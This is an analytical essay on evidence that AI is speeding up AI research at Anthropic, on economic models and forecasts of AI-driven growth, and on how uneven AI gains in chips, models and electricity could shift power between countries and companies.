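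METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but that doesn't establish how much compute went to experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. Greenblatt's weights give a similar answer. If labour and experiment compute grew at the same rate, labour would account for 55% of the gain, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%.

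Tadepalli's figure is based on Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR saw internal data, so METR's guess probably deserves more weight. But Tadepalli's argument matters for the feedback loop, because AI can multiply its own labour, while someone has to build or buy the chips. If more of the acceleration came from extra chips, it should fade sooner when chips run short.

The public can't check most of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which one would need to estimate r. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. It gave METR free use of its models but no other compensation. One member of the METR team turned down a job offer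 from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic had reasons to welcome a finding of rapid progress, since it was preparing to sell shares and its chief executive was campaigning for an industry-wide slowdown. Yet its public statements had been more cautious than METR's. In April it said the effect of AI fell "well short" of a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR thought the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. In a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These differences make it less likely that Anthropic simply steered METR towards a high number.

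The benchmarks themselves are a bigger weakness, because they mostly consist of well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade. Real research involves deciding what is worth doing, and METR says it is uncertain how benchmark results relate to such work.

### What a doubling implies

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. Cotra (2026) explains this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Suppose algorithms used to provide 60% of the growth and compute 40%. If compute still contributes 40, the contribution of algorithms has to rise from 60 to 160, or 2.7 times, for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

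Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so progress that is two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much labour. The necessary multiple keeps rising because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's rough guess for late 2026 is ten. Anthropic's staff report about twelve, but this is weak evidence because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. Kwa recalls a 2025 METR trial in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

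Cotra finds a tenfold gain in labour alarming because it could compound quickly, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But if ten times the labour only doubles the pace of progress, bottlenecks and diminishing returns are already strong, and the next doubling will require several times as much labour again. AI could well provide that labour, since both the number and the quality of AI workers are growing fast.

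A doubling also doesn't show that r is above 1. The equation describes what happens after AI has taken over the research, and METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life", which suggested that this could change soon. Until it does, the pace can keep rising because AI takes over more tasks, even if r is only 0.7. At this stage, a one-off gain from automation would look much the same as the start of an explosion. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is moderately strong evidence that link B of the chain has begun, but weak evidence about how far it will go.

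### What an expert panel expected

A year earlier, few experts had expected AI to advance this quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and others, along with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have been unusually accurate. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's answers to questions about AI research and development, collected between 20 November and 20 December 2025.

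One survey question asked what share of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the best AI model would solve. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. This is limited evidence, because the test set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than earlier models had together solved. But FRI had also found in earlier work that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI on other benchmarks. Forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

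The panel also forecast much slower business growth than an intelligence explosion would probably bring. The median expert thought the value of top AI companies per employee would rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030, which is less than 7% a year. If AI were about to do most of a company's research, this value would probably rise much faster, unless competition forced companies to pass the gains on to customers.

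If the panel's forecast for data centres is roughly right, chips will become scarcer relative to AI labour towards 2030, just when AI may be able to do most of the research. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, 2.6 times as much as in 2024. Kwa estimates that compute is currently tripling every year, which would multiply it by 81 in four years. More efficient chips and a larger share for AI could make up part of the difference, but probably not most of it for the industry as a whole.

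## How AI could speed up economic growth

Scarce chips may slow AI research, but the rest of the economy has many more bottlenecks because so much of its work involves people, buildings and machines. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) quotes two forecasts that show how widely informed people disagree. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise output by roughly 0.9–1.6% in total over ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it could allow growth of 10–20% a year. They are mostly picturing different technologies. Acemoglu has in mind tools that make some office tasks cheaper, while Amodei expects AI that can do nearly everyone's job.

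### An economy as a set of tasks

Economists who model automation usually treat the economy as a fixed set of tasks, such as tilling soil, checking invoices or wiring a house. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once they are cheaper. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point out that the switch gains almost nothing at first, because people and machines cost the same at that point. The benefit comes later, as machines keep improving faster than people do. They estimate that in American private business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have missed at least 87% of its productivity growth since then.

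These estimates are less reliable than they look. Nobody kept a record of when firms automated each task, so Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's answers, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". If firms automated at half the rate those answers imply, the estimated gap falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The models also depend on how well more of one task makes up for a shortage of another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution (σ). With an elasticity of 0.3, if one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, firms use only about 3% more of it relative to the other. At zero, firms need tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. When the elasticity is below 1, some tasks are "weak links" that limit total output even if the supply of all the others is infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from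 AI automation*, cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87, but those figures measure how easily capital replaces labour, which isn't quite the same thing. Much of the dispute about growth depends on this elasticity, which nobody has measured for an economy full of capable AI.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a rule called Hulten's theorem. When a technology makes some tasks slightly cheaper, the gain in national productivity is roughly those tasks' share of output multiplied by the average cost saving. In the first version, from 2024, Acemoglu took the inputs from other people's research:

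- AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value.
- Within ten years, firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those, which comes to 4.6% of output.
- AI would cut the labour cost of those tasks by about 27%, and their total cost by about 14.4%.

The result is

$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

so productivity would be about 0.7% higher after ten years. That is less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year.

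All of these inputs are now out of date. The 20% came from ratings of what GPT-4 could do. Wan and colleagues estimate that in 47% of American occupations, people could do half or more of their tasks much faster with newer models. They used language models to simulate the workers, which may overstate the savings, but they also considered only chatbots, not the agents that now do long jobs alone. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to build a system for one narrow use, and a general model is much cheaper to adapt. The 27% came from experiments in which early chatbots helped people with writing and customer service, and an agent that does the whole job should save more.

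If AI instead affected 30% of output within ten years and cut costs there by 30%, productivity would end up 9% higher, or almost 0.9 percentage points of extra growth a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got a similar figure, 0.7 points, by changing some of Acemoglu's data. Growth like that would be a boom by recent standards, but not unprecedented. However, Hulten's theorem only works well for small changes, and Acemoglu's calculation leaves out what AI could do for research. The method is reasonable for the next few years, but it would be unreliable if AI came to do most of the work.

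### If an economy could build its own workers

At present an economy can use its output to build more machines, but not more workers. If AI and robots could do any job, it could build both. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that growth could then explode, provided that AI fully automated research as well as production. Erdil and Besiroglu give a simple version of the argument:

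$$Y = A\,K^{d}$$

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is everything the economy can build with its own output. The exponent d measures how strongly output responds to an increase in K. While people do most of the work, K consists of machines and buildings, and d is roughly 0.35, so doubling K raises output by about 27%. If K includes workers too, doubling it means doubling everything that goes into production, and d is close to 1.

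Technology improves through research, which the economy also pays for out of its output. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for r, the ratio of how much extra research helps to how fast ideas get harder to find. At that value, doubling research eventually raises the level of technology by about 25%. The estimate is far below those for AI software because it covers the whole economy.

Now suppose the economy doubles both K and its spending on research. With AI workers, output rises 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times. The economy has put in twice as much and got more than twice as much back, so it can pay for the next doubling sooner. With human workers, output rises only about 1.6 times, and each doubling is harder to pay for than the last. Growth accelerates if

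$$r + d > 1$$

so with r at 0.32, d has to be above 0.68. Research can therefore have quite steeply diminishing returns without preventing an explosion, as long as the economy can build workers.

Economic growth might reach 30% a year without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of one at about $15,000, based on the price of chips and a rough estimate of how much computing a human brain does. At that price, an economy would need to save and reinvest only about 20% of its output, as many countries do. But if the brain does ten times as much computing as estimated, the required saving rate is 100%. Chips should keep getting cheaper, so a higher computing requirement would matter less the later such AI arrives.

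The calculation also leaves out robots, which is a larger problem. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot. If every AI worker needed one, the same formula would require a saving rate of over 80%. A robot that ran day and night could work the hours of about four people, which would bring the rate down to about 40%, close to China's. So explosive growth by this route depends on cheap robots as well as cheap chips, unless most AI workers don't need robots. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation and then explosive growth by 2100, but that allows far more time than a generation.

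Other models give large but lower figures. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and got growth of about 18% a year, with wages falling by around 85%, according to Tom Cunningham's collection *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). Researchers at RAND compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. Replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to growth, with a median of 2.6. The researchers treat this as an upper bound because they assumed the AI would be safe and successfully deployed.

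Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a more detailed model of the same loop. Investment pays for chips and better algorithms, which allow AI to automate more tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. While automation is under way in the model, growth runs at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, growth may pass 20% a year once AI can do just 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do somewhere between 50% and 70%.

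The same settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They also imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the total planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. When Potlogea and Ho let investors be uncertain, kept displaced workers from changing jobs and reduced the incentive to do research, growth was still 12% with 40% of tasks automated. However, GATE counts a task as automated as soon as AI can do it, even if no firm has adopted the AI. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), assumes a single planner who invests for the good of everyone. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model, found some of its assumptions about costs controversial but valued it as a starting point for argument. GATE does seem useful for finding out which assumptions lead to explosive growth, but its dates deserve almost no weight.

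### The work that stays human

People often say that if a tenth of all work has to stay human, output can rise at most tenfold, however good AI becomes. That is true only if firms need tasks in strictly fixed proportions. Suppose AI becomes unlimited and practically free at nine tenths of tasks, and let f be the share that stays human, here 0.1. If the people and equipment already doing the human tasks get no help, output rises by a factor of

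$$f^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

which is Jones and Tonetti's formula. Erdil and Besiroglu let everyone who loses a job to AI move into the remaining tasks, along with the equipment. The remaining tenth then gets ten times the resources, and the total gain is ten times as large:

| Elasticity of substitution | Nobody moves | Everybody moves |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | no gain | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
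| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The actual gain is presumably between the two columns, since a redundant accountant can learn to look after the elderly but may never be a good electrician. Even the small gains in the left column would matter a lot if they came quickly. A 2.7-fold rise over 25 years adds about 4 percentage points a year to growth, and a tenfold rise adds almost 10. But these are one-off gains. Once AI has taken over all the work it can, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

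If AI took over only office work and other cognitive tasks, which account for about a third of American output, the gain would be much smaller. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 and no workers moving to other tasks, infinitely productive AI would raise output by 19%. Making all software free would add less than 1%. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate much until AI has removed the vast majority of the weak links. Jones adds that weak links could make the dangers of AI arrive sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman only at hacking would hardly affect growth but could cripple a financial system.

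Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this faster simulation, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. But it starts from growth of 4.2% a year, well above the actual American rate, so its dates are probably too early even if growth follows the same pattern.

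Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti are willing to consider, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The disagreement is mainly about how fast AI and robots will improve, because growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model if machines take over every task.

### Adoption, regulation, energy and construction

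All of these models deal more with what AI could produce than with how quickly firms will use it. The best-known argument for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, which is limited by how fast people and organisations can change. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, good test scores aren't enough, and users have to see how a system performs in practice. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

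Some evidence supports them. Wan and colleagues found little use of Anthropic's Claude for 79% of the tasks on which they predict substantial time savings. Apart from physical work, the main obstacles were privacy rules and company systems that a chatbot couldn't reach. But people may have been using other companies' models for those tasks. Giving an AI access to a firm's files also takes much less time than rebuilding a factory around electric motors did. So low use today is good evidence that adoption lags behind capability, but it only weakly suggests that the lag will last for decades. New firms built around AI could shorten the lag in industries such as software or advertising, though hospitals, power grids and armies will be harder to replace.

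Regulation can create weak links. If the law requires a doctor or a judge to check everything an AI does, part of the work stays human however capable the AI is. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this could prevent explosive growth, because nearly all governments would have to restrict AI for decades, even though each would have strong reasons not to. During the Industrial Revolution, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and England had given up the bans by the 1840s. The parallel is only partial, because limiting a technology's use at home, as many countries have done with nuclear power, is easier than keeping it from foreigners. If only some governments limit AI, the rules may affect where growth happens more than how fast the world economy grows.

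Energy is a distant limit in principle. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use. Even if output and energy use both grew by 30% a year, it would take about 26 years to use it all. The more immediate difficulty is that companies need years to build power stations and connect them to the grid, and extra AI workers can't run until they do.

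The amount that would have to be built is probably the strongest objection to growth as high as 30% a year. America's buildings and equipment are worth between two and three years of its output. To expand them by 30% a year, the country would have to invest at least 60% of its output, about three times the present share. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, investing 20% is enough because AI workers make up for missing buildings and machines. But at that rate, ordinary capital would be worth only about a fifth of one year's output, so each factory, mine and warehouse would have to produce over ten times as much as it does now. Running them around the clock would help, but not nearly enough. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, and they think AI could help to double the higher figure. China invested around 40% of its output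 and used mostly existing technology. Growth of 10–15% therefore seems much easier to imagine than 30%, at least until robots can build most of what an economy needs, including more robots.

### Measured growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Charles Jones's case that this should make people cautious about expecting AI to speed up growth. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived during that period without changing the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. Over a longer period, however, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the rate of world growth has risen about thirtyfold since the first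 farming societies. The American record is the better guide if AI, like electricity, leaves most work to people, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if AI replaced them.

AI had not visibly changed American growth figures by the end of 2025. Output grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by about 1% a year. It is a better indicator of AI's effect than total output, because building data centres raises output before AI has made anyone more productive. The computer boom of the late 1990s arguably added 0.65 percentage points to productivity growth, so a sustained rate above about 1.6% would suggest that AI was having a similar effect.

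Official statistics largely miss free digital services, but counting them probably wouldn't reveal a boom. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that it would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth from 1995 to 2014. The job market shows some signs of change. One study that Karger and colleagues review found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. But Danish researchers found a similar decline that had little to do with whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused at least part of the decline.

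### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, asked what would happen to growth if AI progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and the final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on it, so they probably thought about their answers. But the economists and AI experts in the sample were only about 2.5% of those invited, and just two of the economists came from the group the researchers classed as well known.

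The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and some homes have robots that unload the dishwasher.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
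- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The median forecasts of annual growth in American output, each for the five years up to the date shown, were:

| | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
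|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Forecasts for moderate progress fell between the overall forecast and the forecast for rapid progress. The overall forecast should be roughly the average of those for each scenario, so the economists' figures imply growth of about 2% by 2030 if progress is slow.

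The economists were more optimistic than most official forecasters, but even in their rapid scenario the American economy is only 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. Their main reason was slow adoption, though they also cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. They were very unsure, and their combined forecasts for rapid progress gave a 10% chance that growth would exceed 8.4% a year by 2050.

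AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed. Agents now often finish day-long software jobs, so the software part of the slow scenario looks close to met four years early. This makes moderate and rapid progress more likely, but it would change the growth forecasts little. Even certainty about rapid progress would raise the median economist's growth forecast for 2030 only from 2.5% to 3.3%. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they differed over what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how soon it would come.

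A modest figure for 2030 is easy to defend, because firms would have had almost no time to adopt the new systems. The 3.5% for 2050 is harder to justify. By then firms would have had 20 years to use AI and robots that outperform people at most tasks, yet the total gain of 25% is barely more than Jones and Tonetti get from automating office work alone. The economists' figure is probably too low for the scenario they were given, because it requires either very slow adoption or unusually persistent weak links.

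But none of the median forecasts comes close to giving one country 40% of world output. To reach that share, the United States would need a growth lead of almost six percentage points for 25 years. Even at the AI experts' median of 5.3%, it would grow only about two points faster than the world's recent average of 3%, and other countries would also be using AI to grow faster.

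## How uneven gains could shift power between states and companies

A country's share of world output rises only while it grows faster than the others, so AI could make the whole world richer without changing who is powerful. Take two economies of equal size, one of which grows at 3% a year. The other's share of their joint output would be:

| Growth of the faster economy | After 10 years | After 25 years |
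|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 55% | 62% |
| 10% a year | 66% | 84% |
| 30% a year | 91% | 99.7% |

The ratio between the two outputs changes by the same factor each year. If the economies grow at rates g and h, and the ratio starts at R₀, then after t years it is

$$R_t = R_0\left(\frac{1+g}{1+h}\right)^{t}$$

and the faster economy's share is R/(1+R). The same formula works for a country and the rest of the world. If the United States grew at 10% a year from its present 14.6% of world output, and everyone else at 3%, it would reach 40% in about 21 years. China would need about 15. At 30% growth they would need about six years and four.

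All this assumes that only one economy speeds up. If the other also reaches 30% growth, but two years later, the leader's share of their joint output rises for two years and then levels off at 61%. If the delay is three months, it levels off at 51.5%. So a short head start doesn't change the balance of output much by itself. For growth to upend the world order, either the followers would have to stay slow for many years, or being ahead would have to help the leader pull further ahead.

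### Whether a lead would feed on itself

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country's economic lead could widen by itself. Once an economy can build its own workers, its growth may speed up as it gets larger. In the simplest version, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, with the same constant for both. If the leader starts with 60% of joint output and initially grows at 9% a year, the follower initially grows at 6%. Ten years later, the leader has 86% of joint output.

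Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. If one country with less than half of world output stopped trading with the others, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. Forethought thinks AI could take it past half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would take the American share to about 70%. But Britain started from a very small share and took generations, so this is a weak guide to what a country that is already large could do in 25 years. It seems more plausible that an alliance could outgrow the rest of the world, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

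*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), simulates a leader and a follower that both have AGI. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology, in how widely they use it and in hardware. Better technology leads to wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the technology, and the extra income buys more hardware. Copying and catching up narrow the gaps. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random parameters, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

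That half shouldn't be read as a probability, because it depends on how Sytsma set the inputs. One parameter determines whether a technological lead grows or shrinks on its own, and Sytsma drew its values evenly from −0.3 to 0.5. As a result, roughly 62% of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in, and those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. These figures imply that the leader pulled a hundredfold ahead in about 78% of the runs with an explosion and only about 5% of those without. The upper limit of 0.5 also assumes that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains after rivals copy it, a figure Sytsma chose for simplicity. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2.

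Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Restricting the leader's hardware and slowing its research prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of the runs with one. The model leaves out alliances and most political reactions, which would probably make dominance harder. Still, it helps show how much the case for economic dominance depends on an intelligence explosion whose benefits stay with the leader.

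### Chips and computing power

Chips are the main reason to think the benefits could stay with a few. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022) in 2026. That is less than 4% of the 23 million it estimates for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are slower, and it can't get enough of the fast memory that supplies AI chips with data. American export controls make both problems worse. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's own memory supply that year, it would reach only about 11%.

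China's total computing power is closer to America's than these figures imply, because Nvidia sells to many countries and China already owns many foreign chips. The shares Segal gives for May 2025 imply a fivefold gap. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) cites a range of 50–75% for the American share, and its headline suggests how little outsiders know about China's share. The gap in total computing power would widen if Chinese firms had to rely on Huawei for new chips.

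Satellite images provide a more direct check. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI sites in China. They used the cooling equipment on and around the buildings to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips it had installed. They estimated the campus's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the campus should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, Horinger would fall to about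 3% of the largest site's capacity by early 2028.

A much bigger Chinese site may already exist. Tom's Hardware, citing an anonymous source quoted by Bloomberg, reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only domestic chips, and has switched part of it on. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, a full gigawatt would support about 480,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than half of Huawei's output for 2026, so the site is probably far from full.

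The American advantage in chips also depends on export controls that Washington could reverse quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The article favours keeping the controls, but its numbers are plausible. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year.

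Capital is another barrier. Epoch AI puts spending on AI data centres and equipment at close to $1 trillion a year, or about 0.8% of world output, and few states or companies can compete at that level. But the leading developers have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. Once they have most of it, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's total. The leader's feedback loop would then slow down unless the whole industry built faster.

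### A lead of months in models

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares commercial models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open-weight releases since 2024 were two to six months behind at launch, with no obvious trend. Using a different index, Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

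These figures probably understate how far ahead the leaders are. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. Raschka also counts only released models, while companies such as Anthropic use stronger ones internally. The gap between the best American and Chinese models could plausibly be closer to a year than to three months. A given lag also matters more when progress is faster. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, as METR estimates, it now makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in six.

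Even if the two countries had equally good models, the one with fewer chips would have less AI labour. A country with a fifth of the chips can run roughly a fifth as many copies of a given model. The lag in months between the countries' models matters more for a task that needs only a few copies, such as designing one new weapon. But doing much of the work in an economy depends more on the number of chips, and China is much further behind in chips than in model quality.

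### Copying, foreign sales and electricity

Keeping a technological lead is difficult because followers can copy what the leader had to invent. According to Forethought, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that gave better answers when it had longer to work on them, the announcement and its one graph made similar systems much easier to build. If a company sells access to its AI, rivals can train their own models on the answers. They can also steal secrets, or buy a robot and take it apart. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

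Such an effort would be expensive, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a lot by selling its services to, say, German manufacturers, whose staff would follow the AI's instructions to build better machines in Germany. The German firms might keep most of the gains if several AI companies competed for their business, but a single supplier could charge nearly as much as the service was worth. So how much other countries benefit from buying American AI may depend on how many companies can offer it.

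Open-weight models limit what even a monopolist can charge, since customers won't pay much for work that a free model does well. But Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models never quite catch up. The largest profits would then come from the newest abilities and last for months rather than decades, unless progress sped up so much that a company with a few months' lead was the only one able to do most of the valuable work.

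China's best advantage is probably its ability to build. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe how its huge investment in electricity could help it narrow the gap with the United States. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States. That gap is much smaller than the one in chips, so a shortage of power or buildings is unlikely to hold China back. Spare electricity is of limited use while chips are scarce, but it would matter far more if China learned to make good chips in quantity, or if growth came to depend on robots and factories. The United States therefore looks strongest in the early phase, when AI mostly does work on computers, and China could gain ground later, when physical production is the bottleneck.

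### Companies against governments

AI companies have more money to spend on AI than governments do, and usually understand it better. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Segal, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Segal suggests that companies could set technical standards before governments do, or cut a weaker state off from their models in a dispute over taxes or online content. The threat of being cut off would be serious for a small country that relied on one company's AI to run its hospitals and ministries.

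It is much less serious for the government of the country where the company is based. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary system for testing new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, nonetheless calls the result a licensing system in practice. The forced withdrawal is better evidence of state power than Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, because Anthropic complied even though it lost its most valuable products for almost three weeks. Segal writes that there is little question that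 the Communist Party is in command in China.

Governments also benefit from competition between companies. Sites used by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have each been the world's largest AI data centre at some point, so the US government can usually turn to another supplier. A government would be weaker if one company were far ahead and the armed forces or the tax system couldn't run without that company's models. Even then, the government would have some leverage, because data centres are large, fixed and easy to cut off from the grid.

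Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined, or more than about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion in physical capital and doubled it every month would get there in nine months, perhaps before rivals caught up. But Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, and the government would have plenty of time to intervene. Forethought now thinks faster doubling is more plausible after a software intelligence explosion. Companies seem more likely to gain power over small foreign states, and influence at home through lobbying and expertise, than to defy a major government openly.

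### Middle powers and poorer countries

The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea are trying to become less dependent on the two AI leaders. Everlyn and colleagues count about 15 gigawatts of data centres in Asia outside China and another 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which together is only about half the American total. Segal's warning about a widening gap between leaders and followers applies above all to these countries, which might then never catch up.

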